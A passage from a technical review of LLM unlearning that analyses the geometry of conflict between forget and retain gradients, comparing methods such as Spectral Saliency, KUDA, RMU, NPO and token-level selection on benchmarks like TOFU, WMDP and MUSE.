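2. Split it into components by singular value decomposition.
3. Keep a fixed fraction of the components, starting with the strongest, and discard the rest.
4. Add the remaining components back together and use the result for the update.

The method saves computation because it doesn't need separate forget and retain gradients, but without them it necessarily relies on the assumption that a weak component is a conflicting one.

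#### What the theory establishes

Write G_f and G_r for the forget and retain gradients of one matrix. For an input direction v, the vectors G_f·v and G_r·v give the changes that each gradient would make to the matrix's response. Bai and colleagues define the alignment a as the cosine of the angle between these two vectors, so −1 means that they point in exactly opposite directions. The singular value is the length of the vectors' sum, which gives

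σ² = |G_f·v|² + |G_r·v|² + 2·|G_f·v|·|G_r·v|·a

A component can be weak either because both vectors are short or because they cancel. If σ is at most a fraction ρ of their combined length, |G_f·v| + |G_r·v|, and ρ is below 0.71, then a is at most 2ρ² − 1. For example, if σ is half the combined length, the angle between the vectors is at least 120 degrees. The bound follows from geometry and requires no assumption about the model.

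This kind of conflict doesn't always worsen one of the losses. When the two vectors had equal lengths and were 120 degrees apart, the combined step lowered both losses. Bai and colleagues prove that a component improves one loss and worsens the other if a is less than −r, where r is the length of the shorter vector divided by that of the longer. For lengths of 1 and 2, the threshold is −0.5, or 120 degrees, which is also where forgetting stopped with λ at 2. The proof assumes a small step and smooth losses, meaning the gradients don't change too abruptly as the weights move.

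They interpret this as an unavoidable trade-off, but the proof covers only updates along that one component. A different output direction for the same input could still improve both losses, unless the two vectors point in exactly opposite directions.

The method also relies on conflicting components being weaker than those in which the gradients agree. Proving this requires a stronger assumption, called bounded spectral disparity. The forget and retain gradients must each have about the same strength in every input direction that the update uses. If one gradient is ten times as long as the other, the squared strengths must stay within about 17% of their average, even when one component is in perfect conflict and the other in perfect agreement.

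That seems doubtful for language models. The gradient of a weight matrix is a sum over tokens, and each term contains the matrix's input activations. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* found that a few directions account for most of the variation in the MLP activations of Llama-3.1-8B, so the gradients are probably concentrated in a few directions too. Bai and colleagues state that the spread is usually much smaller within the directions that matter, but report no measurements of it.

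Even when the weak components do conflict, discarding them may not increase forgetting. In the three-component example, B and C both conflict, and both are weaker than A:

| Update | Fall in forget loss | Fall in retain loss | Length of update | Forget fall per unit of length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 5 | 9 | 3.74 | 1.34 |
| A and B | 2 | 11 | 3.61 | 0.55 |
| A only | 6 | 3 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
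| A, B and C at equal strength | 3 | 3 | 1.73 | 1.73 |

Discarding C, the weakest component, cuts forgetting by more than half, because the forget gradient was the stronger of the two in that component. Discarding B as well raises forgetting above its original level. The theory identifies components that trade one loss against the other, but a component's singular value does not show which loss the component improves.

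#### What the experiments found

The method's best-supported results are for image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, Bai and colleagues measured the gap between each unlearned model and a retrained one. When the task was to forget 10% of the images, adding their method to SalUn, which updates only the weights with the largest gradients, reduced the average gap from 1.21 to 1.10 percentage points over five runs. Keeping 70% of the components worked best, while keeping only 10% gave a gap of 1.86, so most of the components outside the top tenth were useful.

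The language-model experiments used TOFU and Llama-2-7B. They added the method to two existing ones. One trains the model to say that it doesn't know, and the other makes its predictions on forget text more uncertain. Testing both with three sizes of forget set gave six comparisons. The average of the forgetting and utility scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.0125.

| Base method and share of authors forgotten | Change in forgetting | Change in utility | Change in average |
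|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain predictions, 1% | +0.044 | +0.023 | +0.034 |
| Uncertain predictions, 5% | +0.015 | −0.024 | −0.005 |
| Uncertain predictions, 10% | +0.005 | +0.017 | +0.011 |
| "I don't know", 1% | +0.032 | +0.019 | +0.025 |
| "I don't know", 5% | +0.013 | −0.001 | +0.006 |
| "I don't know", 10% | +0.006 | +0.002 | +0.004 |

Forgetting improved in all six cases, but almost four fifths of the total gain comes from the two smallest tasks, each with 40 questions to forget. The paper also does not report how much the results for the language models vary between runs.

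It is also unclear whether less conflict produced the gain. Bai and colleagues didn't measure the alignment of the components they discarded, or compare their method with discarding the same number at random. They decomposed only the matrices that compute queries, keys and values in the attention blocks, and kept the strongest 20% of components. In the MLP blocks, which may hold much of the factual knowledge, they selected individual weights instead, much as SalUn does.

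That selection also has some theoretical support. Two numbers can cancel, even partly, only if they have opposite signs, so if the forget and retain gradients for one weight mostly cancel, a small change to that weight must improve one loss and worsen the other. This argument doesn't need the doubtful assumption about equal strengths, but it too leaves open which loss improves.

In *Spectral Unlearning*, Choi and colleagues do the reverse and also get gains. Their ideal update gives all components equal strength, as Muon does, which amplifies the weak ones. On Zephyr-7B, they replaced AdamW with SOAP, an optimiser that approximates this update. With NPO, accuracy on the WMDP biology questions fell to 40.9% under SOAP, compared with 51.2% under AdamW, and MMLU accuracy was slightly higher, at 55.8% compared with 54.2%. With RMU, the two optimisers differed by about a point or less on both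 tests.

If weak components were generally harmful, amplifying them should have made unlearning worse. The two papers used different models and base methods, so each result could hold in its own setting. Choi and colleagues also changed the whole optimiser, so part of their gain may come from reducing the loss faster. Neither paper's benchmark scores measure the interference between components.

### Where the first-order account fails

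The calculation treats the gradients as constant during a step, but they change as the weights move. The rate of that change is the curvature of the loss. Suppose the forget gradient has length 1 and the forget loss curves upwards at a rate h along the update. A step of length s then lowers the forget loss by

c·s − ½h·s²

where c is the fall per unit of length from the first table. Long steps overshoot, so there is a best length, c/h, which gives a fall of c²/(2h).

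Curvature increases the effect of a poor update direction. When c drops from 0.71 at 90 degrees to 0.50 at 120 degrees, the largest possible fall halves if the curvature is the same, whereas at a fixed update length the fall shrinks by only 29%. Conflict can halve the forgetting per step even when a developer tunes the learning rate for each case, because a poorer direction also makes the best update shorter.

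Some forget losses curve downward, so a long step can lower them by more than the first-order calculation predicts. This can happen under gradient ascent, because the gradient grows as forgetting proceeds.

In RMU, and in methods with a KL retain loss, the retain loss starts a run at its minimum, where its gradient is zero. Almost any first step therefore raises the loss by an amount that depends on the curvature, and a first-order estimate misses this increase.

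HAMU, a method by Chen, Niu and colleagues, provides a practical check on the first-order formula. It chooses each update so that, according to the formula, one of the two losses improves by at least a set amount. On a small image classifier, the actual improvement was almost exactly proportional to the required one when they applied the requirement layer by layer. On Llama-2-7B, the version meant to improve the retain loss made it slightly worse. It met the requirement after they lowered the learning rate and reduced the required improvement in proportion. The formula can therefore be accurate for small steps and still get the sign wrong at a learning rate that researchers use.

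#### Adaptive optimisers

AdamW doesn't follow the summed gradient even when the step is small. Choi and colleagues show that without its running averages and weight decay, AdamW becomes sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount, η, and uses only the sign of its gradient to set the direction. The length of the update then doesn't depend on the length of the gradient, so conflict changes the update's direction but no longer shortens it.

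Sign descent can move the weights in a very different direction from a plain gradient step. Suppose a model has two weights, a forget gradient of (3, 1) and a retain gradient of (−2, −5), which sum to (1, −4). A plain step changes the forget loss by −η(3·1 − 1·4), raising it by η. Sign descent uses (1, −1) instead and lowers the forget loss by 2η. With gradients of (1, 2) and (4, −3), the plain step lowers the forget loss by 3η and sign descent raises it by η. The dot product of the two gradients is negative in both examples, so a negative dot product doesn't predict whether sign descent will help or hurt forgetting.

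The running averages in real AdamW soften this effect, but they also bring in gradients from earlier steps. Measuring the forgetting in an AdamW run therefore requires the dot product of the forget gradient with the actual change in the weights. Spectral Saliency has the same issue. Its proofs are about plain gradient steps, but Bai and colleagues used AdamW for their language models. AdamW rescales each weight's update after the method has discarded the weak components, which can bring some of them back.

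Each forget gradient is an average over a batch of examples whose individual gradients may point in opposing directions, so they can partly cancel before the retain gradient is added.

#### A falling loss that isn't removal

The formula predicts the fall in the forget loss, but that loss can fall while the knowledge stays in the weights. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* reports that RMU lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on WMDP cybersecurity questions from 57.6% to 28.7%. After retraining on some of the facts, the model scored 54.6% on the held-out ones, regaining about 90% of the lost accuracy.

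The same experiments include two models that scored nearly the same after unlearning but very differently after retraining. Both were trained with a forget loss that pushes the outputs of the MLP blocks to be perpendicular to the original ones, with the strongest directions of variation removed first. One run also used CIR, which filters the gradient. Retraining raised accuracy from 26.0% to 52.0% without the filter, but only from 25.9% to 31.6% with it.

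The paper's explanation is again the dominant directions in the activations. In its simplified model of training, the share of a change along one direction that relearning reverses is about

1 − exp(−k · variance · number of steps)

where k is a constant. If an attack reverses 90% of the change along one direction, it reverses only about 21% along a direction with a tenth of the variance.

These directions describe activations, whereas Bai and colleagues decompose gradients. The two probably overlap, because each matrix's gradient contains the activations that enter it. If they do, keeping only the strongest components concentrates the update where relearning can reverse it most easily, even if each step removes more of the target knowledge. Bai and colleagues didn't test relearning, but Choi and colleagues did on TOFU. Their equal-strength approach left less of the forgotten text recoverable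 than AdamW did with gradient difference, NPO and RMU. This result fits the explanation, although facts learned by fine-tuning, like those in TOFU, can be easier to remove than knowledge from pre-training.

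## Conflict between forgetting and retaining in real training runs

Fang and colleagues tracked the angle between the forget and retain gradients during two 600-step unlearning runs on WMDP, one with RMU and one with their own method, KUDA. Under RMU, the angle was mostly between 90 and 120 degrees, especially in the early and middle parts of the run. Under KUDA, it fluctuated around 90 degrees. They tuned the methods so that the two models forgot about equally well, and the KUDA model kept more general knowledge, scoring 54.50% on MMLU compared with 51.85% for the RMU model. They conclude that KUDA does less damage because its two objectives conflict less.

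### A retain set chosen to cause conflict

For these runs, Fang and colleagues replaced Wikitext with their harmless text on topics close to the hazardous ones, because they wanted enough conflict to study. Harmless virology text activates many of the same neurons as hazardous virology text, so an update that disrupts one tends to disrupt the other, and the retain loss then pulls the same weights back. They expected little conflict with Wikitext, which is almost unrelated to the hazardous topics.

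They report no angles for Wikitext, so this expectation is untested. RMU's higher MMLU score with Wikitext is consistent with the expectation, but it is weak evidence because Wikitext's overlap with MMLU could keep the score high even if the angle were the same.

Some conflict is in fact built into RMU. Its retain gradient is zero on the first step. Suppose that this step changes the weights by −η·g_f. The activations on retain text then drift by about −η·J·g_f, where J is the table of how much each weight affects those activations. If the forget gradient is the same on the second step, its dot product with the new retain gradient is

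g_f·g_r = −2η·|J·g_f|²

averaged over the retain tokens. This can't be positive. Any retain text that the forget step disturbs will therefore produce conflict early in the run, at least with plain gradient steps, and Wikitext should be no exception. But the forget step probably disturbs encyclopedia articles less than biology papers, so Wikitext should give a shorter retain gradient and an angle closer to 90 degrees.

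### KUDA's loss and projection

RMU pulls activations on forget text towards a fixed vector. KUDA only turns them away from where they started. With s for the cosine similarity between a current activation and the original one, its forget loss is

L_forget = −(2/β) · average over forget text of log σ(β(1 − s))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant. Lowering s reduces the loss, but by less as s gets smaller. With β = 2, the loss's slope with respect to s drops from 1 at the start to 0.24 once the activation is perpendicular to the original. The retain loss penalises the distance between current and original activations on retain text, much as in RMU, but KUDA adds the two losses without a weight.

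KUDA's forget gradient would be zero at the start in exact arithmetic, because s is already at its maximum. Rounding errors presumably make it nonzero in practice, so the first few angles probably mean little.

KUDA trains one matrix in each of a few MLP blocks (layers 6 to 9 in the WMDP ablation), and filters each update as follows:

1. Before training, run the original model on retain text and collect the inputs to each of these matrices.
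2. Find the directions in which those inputs vary, and how strongly.
3. Keep only the directions whose strength is below a threshold, τ.
4. At each training step, project the gradient of the summed loss onto the directions that remain.

If an update to a weight matrix acts only on input directions that retain text never uses, the matrix's output on that text doesn't change. Fang and colleagues found that restricting updates to these directions, known as the null space, blocks too much forgetting, because the forget text relies on many of the directions that retain text uses. They therefore also allowed updates along directions that retain text uses only weakly, with a threshold τ setting how weak the use must be. Lowering τ preserved more of the model's MMLU score but weakened forgetting.

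Unlike other projection methods, which compare the forget and retain gradients directly, this one never calculates the angle between them, but it can still affect that angle. A projected step barely changes the activations on retain text, so the retain loss produces only a small correction, and the dot product from the RMU calculation shrinks towards zero.

### Loss and projection tested separately

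To see which part of KUDA mattered, Fang and colleagues combined each forget loss with either the projection or the usual weighted sum of losses. They tested these combinations on WMDP, with the related retain text, and on a MUSE task in which the model must forget the Harry Potter novels but retain information about them from a fan wiki. The WMDP scores are average accuracy on the hazardous questions and accuracy on MMLU, while the MUSE scores measure how closely the model's answers match the correct ones.

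| Task | Forget loss | Method | Score on target (lower is better) | Score on retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | RMU | Weighted sum | 28.17 | 51.85 |
| WMDP | RMU | Projection | 27.45 | 51.22 |
| WMDP | KUDA | Weighted sum | 28.60 | 52.48 |
| WMDP | KUDA | Projection | 27.40 | 55.50 |
| MUSE | RMU | Weighted sum | 30.92 | 58.37 |
| MUSE | RMU | Projection | 34.58 | 53.60 |
| MUSE | KUDA | Weighted sum | 31.67 | 55.95 |
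| MUSE | KUDA | Projection | 32.48 | 63.11 |

With KUDA's loss, projection raised MMLU by three points and slightly improved forgetting. With RMU's loss, projection slightly increased forgetting but slightly reduced general knowledge on WMDP, and it made both scores worse on MUSE. Replacing RMU's loss with KUDA's under the weighted sum raised MMLU by only 0.63 points, so neither change alone did much for MMLU.

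The three-point gain may be closer to two points, because the MMLU score for KUDA with projection appears elsewhere in the paper as 54.50% rather than 55.50%. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 0.4 points. Even the smaller gain is therefore probably real, but the differences of 0.63 points could easily be noise.

Fang and colleagues attribute RMU's poor results with projection to its use of squared distance for both losses, which they think makes conflict more likely. That doesn't explain why removing directions important to retain text fails to protect that text. Tuning may be part of the reason, since their procedure for choosing τ also adjusts β, which RMU doesn't have. The angles for the two mixed combinations would have helped explain the result. If RMU with projection also stayed near 90 degrees and still lost as much MMLU accuracy, the angle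 couldn't be what protects general knowledge.

### The G-effect: measuring conflict by layer and stage

An angle leaves out the lengths of the gradients, so it doesn't show how much harm a step does. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* proposes a measure that includes them, the gradient effect or G-effect:

G-effect on a set of text = (gradient of the unlearning objective) · (gradient of the prediction loss on that text)

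By the first-order formula, a small plain gradient step changes the prediction loss on that text by −η times the G-effect, so a negative G-effect means the model gets worse at the text. A developer wants a strongly negative G-effect on the forget set and a G-effect of zero or more on the retain set. A negative G-effect on the retain set means that forgetting conflicts with retaining.

The paper also justifies the measure for a run of many steps. It expands the whole run around the starting weights, which places a matrix between the two gradients:

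A = I − η · (sum of the loss's curvature matrices over the steps)

I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The paper then replaces A with a single number, assuming that A stretches all directions by nearly the same factor. This matters most when gradients are almost perpendicular. If the factors range from 0.9 to 1.1, for example, the replacement can give the wrong sign at any angle within about six degrees of 90. The paper acknowledges that the assumption may hide important properties of the model. It recalculates the G-effect at each step to avoid relying on the starting weights throughout.

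The paper's main experiments used about 60 steps to remove 5% of the invented authors in TOFU from Llama-2-7B. With gradient ascent, the G-effects were in the hundreds at most before step 20, and the forgetting could exceed the damage to the retain set. Between steps 20 and 40, the G-effect on the forget set reached about −350,000, and the damage to the retain set was as large or larger. Both values then returned towards zero, but the model didn't recover, because the earlier damage had accumulated. The extreme values between steps 20 and 40 came from the gradient of log p, which contains a factor of 1/p that exceeded 10¹⁷ around step 30.

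Under NPO, the G-effects were thousands of times smaller. With β at 1 or 2, the harm to the retain set was also smaller than the effect on the forget set. NPO's weights tended to be larger for examples that did little harm to the retain set, but these examples often contributed less to forgetting. Weighting individual tokens instead of whole answers worked better, with a G-effect of about −300 on the forget set and close to zero on the retain set. Much of the conflict under NPO is therefore avoidable and depends on which tokens the update emphasises.

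Training the model to give a substitute answer reduced its knowledge of the forget set only early in the run. Later steps began to restore that knowledge.

The paper also measured G-effects by layer. Under both gradient ascent and NPO, they were largest in the first third of the layers, which the paper takes as a sign that unlearning distorts general knowledge stored there. But the G-effect is a dot product, so it can be large simply because the gradients are long. The pattern therefore doesn't show that the angle between the two objectives' gradients is wider in the early layers.

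For RMU, the paper measured the forget loss alone at layers 11, 22 and 33. At layer 22, the G-effect was strongly negative on the forget set and similarly negative on the retain set, so each step harmed retained knowledge about as much as it removed the targeted knowledge. At layer 33, the G-effect was unstable. Dang and colleagues had found that RMU became ineffective from layer 11 onwards in Zephyr-7B, so the best layer seems to depend on the model and the task.

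Without a retain loss, all the existing objectives harmed the retain set. The paper then tested three retain losses alongside NPO. Ordinary prediction loss and KL divergence both helped, and KL divergence helped more. RMU's retain loss had a very small effect that kept changing sign. The small size alone means little because RMU normally multiplies this loss by a large weight, but that weight would not stop the sign from changing.

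G-effects are more useful for comparing stages than for predicting exact changes in loss. The paper's benchmark runs used AdamW and capped the length of the gradient, so the weights didn't move in proportion to the raw gradients in the formula. The pattern could also differ for a topic learned in pre-training.

### The smallest possible cost of forgetting

A negative dot product means that the forget gradient alone would harm the retain set, but other useful updates might not. In their study of how hard unlearning can be, Chen, Niu and colleagues calculated the smallest change in the retain loss that a given amount of forgetting requires. They limited the update to length R and required the forget loss to improve by at least Q.

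Reversing the sign of their forget gradient, so that a negative dot product marks conflict, gives a result in terms of two angles. Let φ be the angle between the gradients, and let ψ be the angle whose cosine is Q/(R·|g_f|), the required share of the greatest forgetting possible at that length. When φ is larger than ψ,

smallest change in retain loss = −R·|g_r|·cos(φ − ψ)

A negative change is an improvement. When φ is no larger than ψ, the update can follow the retain gradient and still forget enough, so the change is −R·|g_r|. The table gives the changes in units of R·|g_r|.

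| Angle between gradients | 50% of greatest forgetting | 87% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | −1.00 | −0.87 | −0.50 |
| 90° | −0.87 | −0.50 | 0.00 |
| 105° | −0.71 | −0.26 | +0.26 |
| 120° | −0.50 | 0.00 | +0.50 |
| 150° | 0.00 | +0.50 | +0.87 |

Harm to retention increases with the angle, but at 120 degrees a step can still achieve 87% of the maximum forgetting without harming retention. To first order, the angles that Fang and colleagues measured for RMU therefore didn't force individual steps to harm retention much. RMU's lower MMLU score could instead come from the direction of its summed gradient, from curvature, or from damage to knowledge that the retain text doesn't cover.

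The result assumes that R is small enough for first-order predictions to be accurate and that the required forgetting is attainable, meaning Q is at most R·|g_f|. Chen, Niu and colleagues estimate the error at no more than half the learning rate times the largest curvature. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a curvature of 200, typical of small image classifiers, that is 1%. They give no comparable estimate for language models, and their sign error on Llama-2-7B occurred at the same learning rate. They also show that if the retain loss has high enough curvature, forgetting can unavoidably increase that loss even when the gradients agree.

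The dot product also tracks the change in retain loss only when the gradients' lengths are fixed. With R = 1 and a required forgetting of 0.87, the best update leaves the retain loss unchanged if both gradients have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart, which gives a dot product of −0.5. If the retain gradient is ten times as long and the angle is 93 degrees, the dot product is still about −0.5, but the update can lower the retain loss by about 4.6. The dot product therefore can't be used to rank two tasks by difficulty unless the gradients' lengths are similar.

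In their experiments, the dot product did follow the similarity of the data. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and built five forget sets, ranging from photographs of a single class to a random mixture of all classes. The more the forget set resembled the retain set, the stronger the conflict, with a correlation of at least 0.986 across the five sets. Greater similarity also reduced how much both losses could be improved, even for unlearning methods that don't use the dot product. In a longer run, with half of the forget set drawn from the mixture, conflict also grew as unlearning went on. They suggest that fewer of the remaining update directions improve both losses.

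Experiments on Llama-2-7B used a version of TOFU in which the retain set could include paraphrases of the forget set. The average gradient dot product, with its sign reversed, was −0.00061 with paraphrases and −0.00040 without. Each gradient's length was capped at 1. At that length, both values would mean angles within a twentieth of a degree of 90, but shorter gradients would put the angles further from 90. Most of the methods tested still failed to improve both losses, so angles near 90 degrees are not enough to make unlearning easy.

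### What an angle can show

Two unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of millions of weights are almost exactly perpendicular. An angle near 90 degrees may therefore mean only that two gradients are largely unrelated, but an angle of 120 degrees is very unlikely to occur by chance.

Noise also pulls measured angles towards 90 degrees. Fang and colleagues trained with batches of only four examples, so their gradients varied a lot for reasons unrelated to the topic. If half of each gradient's squared length were independent noise, a true angle of 120 degrees would be measured as about 104. The conflict between the full forget and retain sets could therefore be stronger than the measured angles indicate.

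A method doesn't have a single angle, since the angle depends on the retain set and changes as the weights move. Fang and colleagues compared methods on the same retain set, which addresses only part of this problem. Their two runs also differed in the forget loss, the trained weights and the projection, so the link between a smaller angle and a better MMLU score is a correlation. A causal test would have to change the angle while keeping the rest of the method fixed.

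The angle between the gradients also doesn't show whether the knowledge has left the weights. Fang and colleagues tested KUDA's forgetting by checking for traces of the training data, attacking the model with prompts, and reducing the numerical precision of its weights. None of these tests involves retraining the model on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on the others. KUDA's near-perpendicular gradients are therefore evidence about retained capability, but they don't show whether less conflict makes forgetting more complete.

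## Disagreement within the data to be forgotten

The forget gradient is an average over many examples, so the parts those examples don't share cancel out. An update can therefore lose much of its forgetting effect even before a retain gradient is added. This could help explain why Deeb and Roger could often recover facts even from models unlearned with no retain loss.

### What an average keeps

Suppose a batch has n examples whose gradients all have length 1, and let ρ be the average cosine between two different gradients. The squared length of their mean is

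|mean|² = (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

Multiplying out the square of the sum gives n products of a gradient with itself, each equal to 1, and n(n − 1) products of different gradients, which average ρ. Dividing the total by n² gives the formula.

By the first-order formula, a small plain gradient step lowers the average forget loss by η times this squared length:

| Average cosine ρ | Fall in loss, 16 examples | Fall per unit of length, 16 examples | Fall in loss, 1,000 examples |
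|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00η | 1.00 | 1.00η |
| 0.5 | 0.53η | 0.73 | 0.50η |
| 0.1 | 0.16η | 0.40 | 0.10η |
| 0 | 0.06η | 0.25 | 0.001η |

With 16 examples, lowering ρ from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the forgetting per step by about 70%. Part of this reduction comes from the shorter update, so a higher learning rate can make up for it. The rest is harder to recover because the mean gradient is already the steepest direction for the average forget loss. By contrast, when the forget and retain gradients conflict, another direction usually produces more forgetting without reducing retention.

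The formula also limits how strongly the gradients in a forget set can oppose one another on average. A squared length can't be negative, so ρ can't be lower than −1/(n − 1), which is −0.067 for 16 examples and −0.001 for 1,000. Particular pairs of facts may still oppose each other strongly, but the main problem in a large forget set is dilution, where perpendicular gradients don't undo one another but each gets only a small share of the step.

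A topic like virology consists of thousands of facts. As a simplified case, suppose that each fact's gradient has one part that it shares with all the others and one part of its own, with ρ at 0.1. Training then takes one small step for each of 1,000 facts. If the gradients stay constant, each fact's forget loss falls by

η(1,000 × 0.1 + 0.9) = 100.9η

The shared direction contributes 100η of this and the fact's own direction contributes 0.9η. More than 99% of the forgetting therefore comes from the shared direction, which makes up only a tenth of each gradient's squared length.

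If movement in the shared direction mainly teaches the model not to answer questions on the topic, the result is suppression. Reversing that movement would bring back nearly all the facts, which is roughly what happened in Deeb and Roger's retraining tests. RMU's effect on Zephyr-7B is also consistent with suppression, since much of it depended on one direction per topic. Real gradients change during training, so the 99% is an illustration, not an estimate.

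### Targets that agree

*Beyond Forgetting* has the clearest demonstration that pushing activations in inconsistent directions can stop a model from forgetting. The experiment used RAd, a relative of RMU that moves each activation on forget text from its original value, h₀, towards h₀ + c·u, where u is a random vector. It compared two runs on Zephyr-7B, both with a retain loss: one kept u fixed throughout, and in the other u was redrawn at every step.

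| Model | WMDP accuracy | MMLU accuracy | Cosine with original activations on WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.4% | 58.4% | |
| Fixed u | 26.5% | 56.4% | 0.11 |
| New u at every step | 53.1% | 58.2% | 0.98 |

The fixed target removed 95% of the model's above-chance WMDP score and the changing target removed 4%.

The paper attributes the failure to gradient cancellation, in which steps in perpendicular directions undo each other. That isn't quite enough, because perpendicular steps don't undo each other. After 500 of them, an activation would still be about 22 step lengths from where it began. The average of the loss gives a fuller explanation. If u is equally likely to point in any direction, then

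average over u of ‖h − h₀ − c·u‖² = ‖h − h₀‖² + c²

This is lowest when h equals h₀, so drawing a new u each time turns the forget loss into a second retain loss on the forget text.

The result may not carry over to RMU, whose target is c·u without h₀. Without h₀, averaging over random directions would pull the activations towards zero, which could destroy information instead of preserving it. RMU's random vectors also point in partly similar directions, so their average keeps about 87% of the length of a single one. A model trained with RMU would probably still forget a good deal with a new u at every step.

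Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *AIM*, ran into cancellation between examples instead of between steps. They wanted vision-language models, which answer questions about images, to forget particular people. Their method first learns a single pattern of pixel changes that, when added to any photograph of those people, makes the model reply that it doesn't know. It then trains the image encoder, which turns pixels into activations, to produce the same activations without the pattern. At the start of this second stage, the forget gradient is

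−2 · average over images of Jᵀ·Δ

Here Δ is the shift that the pattern causes in an image's activations, and J is again the table of how each weight affects those activations. If the shifts point in unrelated directions, the average is close to zero and the encoder barely changes.

Lee, Jang and colleagues prevent this by rewarding agreement between the shifts while the model learns the pattern. They scale each shift to length 1 and use the squared length of the mean as the reward, which applies the averaging formula to activations. They tested the method on LLaVA-1.5-7B, using a benchmark with 10% of the people to be forgotten. Before unlearning, the word overlap between the model's answers about those people and the correct answers was 57.5. It fell to 49.9 with the full method, but was 58.8 without the reward for agreement and 59.4 when a random vector replaced the learned target. The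 comparison supports their explanation, although all the results come from one random seed and even the full method produced only modest forgetting.

Lee, Jang and colleagues also measured the forget gradients of individual images at the first step of the second stage. The cosines between these gradients were high at every layer. Because they had already trained the targets to agree, this finding shows that a method can create agreement, but it is weak evidence of how much agreement exists without such training.

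### Tokens that carry no facts

Disagreement can also arise within a single sentence. In "The World Health Organization was founded in 1948", only the last token or two give the date. Most of the other tokens follow from grammar or from the name, but gradient ascent on the sentence's loss pushes their probabilities down too.

In *Unlearning What Matters*, Wu and Zhou (2026) try to confine the update to the tokens that hold the knowledge. Their method, TokenUnlearn, works on questions and answers:

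1. Mask all the nouns in the question and measure how much the log-probability of each answer token changes.
2. Measure the model's uncertainty (entropy) at each answer token.
3. Rescale both measures to run from 0 to 1, then combine them with weights of 0.7 and 0.3.
4. Either train only on the highest-scoring tokens or give each token a weight that rises with its score.

The masking step makes sense, because a date that depends on the name in the question should become less likely when the name is masked. The case for entropy is weaker. A model is uncertain wherever several wordings would fit, whether or not the text states a fact, and it is usually confident about facts it has memorised well. Wu and Zhou acknowledge this last point and use entropy to find facts that the model has learned only weakly.

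The TokenUnlearn paper applies its method to gradient ascent, weighted gradient ascent, NPO and RMU, using TOFU, WMDP and three models of different sizes. It reports better forgetting and retention than with the same methods applied to every token.

They argue theoretically that selecting tokens improves the signal-to-noise ratio. The argument assumes that the useful tokens' gradients point, on average, in directions that remove the knowledge, and that all other tokens' gradients are perpendicular to those directions. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens with gradients of length 1. Four tokens carry the fact and have gradients that point in the same direction, while the other 16 gradients are perpendicular to those four and to each other. The sum of all 20 gradients has a length of 5.7, and its component in the useful direction is 4. Dropping the other 16 tokens raises the forgetting of the fact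 per unit of update length from 0.71 to 1.

At a fixed learning rate, dropping the other tokens doesn't change the update's effect on the four useful ones, since perpendicular gradients don't affect their loss. Wu and Zhou say that selection strengthens the signal from each remaining token, but their loss is a plain sum, so this would happen only if the code also divides by the number of tokens or the optimiser rescales the update. Under their assumption, the main benefit of selection with a plain gradient step would be less damage elsewhere.

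The assumption is convenient because it rules out tokens that both carry the fact and support general ability. Still, the G-effect measurements on NPO give the practical conclusion some independent support, since weighting individual tokens worked better than weighting whole answers.

### Formats and phrasings

Zhong, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Harmonizing Multi-Objective LLM Unlearning via Unified Domain Representation and Bidirectional Logit Distillation*, found that the format of the training text affects how well gradients agree. They gave a model three objectives:

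- remove the Harry Potter books while keeping general knowledge
- keep knowledge of neighbouring topics
- resist prefilling attacks, in which an attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer to steer it into complying

The text for these objectives came in different formats, including raw book passages and question-and-answer pairs. Early in training, the cosine between the gradients of any two objectives was only about 0.04 to 0.08. The cosines became strongly positive when all the text was rewritten as questions and answers. Every objective used the same loss in both cases, so the loss can't explain the change.

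With three gradients and a cosine of 0.06, the averaging formula gives 0.37, barely above the 0.33 for perpendicular gradients. Zhong and colleagues describe these gradients as conflicting, but the cosines are positive, so averaging dilutes them. This dilution doesn't come purely from disagreement about what to forget, because one of the three objectives is about retention and another includes it.

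The higher cosines may arise because gradients computed from text in one format all change how the model answers questions in general. They don't necessarily show that the objectives change the knowledge itself in similar ways. Zhong and colleagues measured gradients only in the last three layers of Llama 3.2 3B, close to the output, where the form of an answer probably matters a great deal. The complete method performed well, lowering the forgetting score from 32.1 to 2.7 and the success rate of prefilling attacks from 70.5% to 12.5%, while MMLU fell from 60.8% to 59.2%. However, it also uses a new loss and extra pairs of contrasting examples, so these scores don't isolate the benefit of a common format.

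Using only one format may also narrow what the model forgets. In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) unlearned facts about well-known people and then measured the probability of the correct answer in several formats. They used question-and-answer pairs for rejection tuning, which trains a model to refuse questions about the target, and ordinary prose for gradient ascent.

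| Method | Reduction on direct questions | Reduction on fill-in-the-blank | Reduction on multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection tuning | 58.12% | 34.03% | 5% |
| Gradient ascent | | 48.95% | 20.03% |

The multiple-choice reductions look larger when corrected for chance. For example, if the probability of the correct letter started at 80%, a 20% reduction would take it to 64%, which is 29% of the way to chance. Rejection tuning would still cover only about 7% of that distance.

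Ye and colleagues point out that the answer to a multiple-choice question is a letter, and unlearning never made that letter less likely. They suspect that the methods mostly teach models to avoid particular words. A gradient step on one phrasing lowers the forget loss on another only to the extent that their gradients agree, so poor transfer suggests weak agreement, although Ye and colleagues didn't measure gradients. In Deeb and Roger's experiments, however, unlearning from plain sentences did transfer to multiple-choice questions.

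Adding more phrasings to the forget set would widen its coverage but weaken each step's effect on any one phrasing. If the gradients for four phrasings agreed as little as Zhong and colleagues' objectives did, a step on all four would lower the loss on each by about 0.3η, compared with η for a step on that phrasing alone. Using a shared format avoids this problem, but Zhong and colleagues tested forgetting with open-ended questions much like the ones they trained on. Their forgetting score therefore can't show whether the model would still recognise the answers in a list.

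### Facts the model never learned

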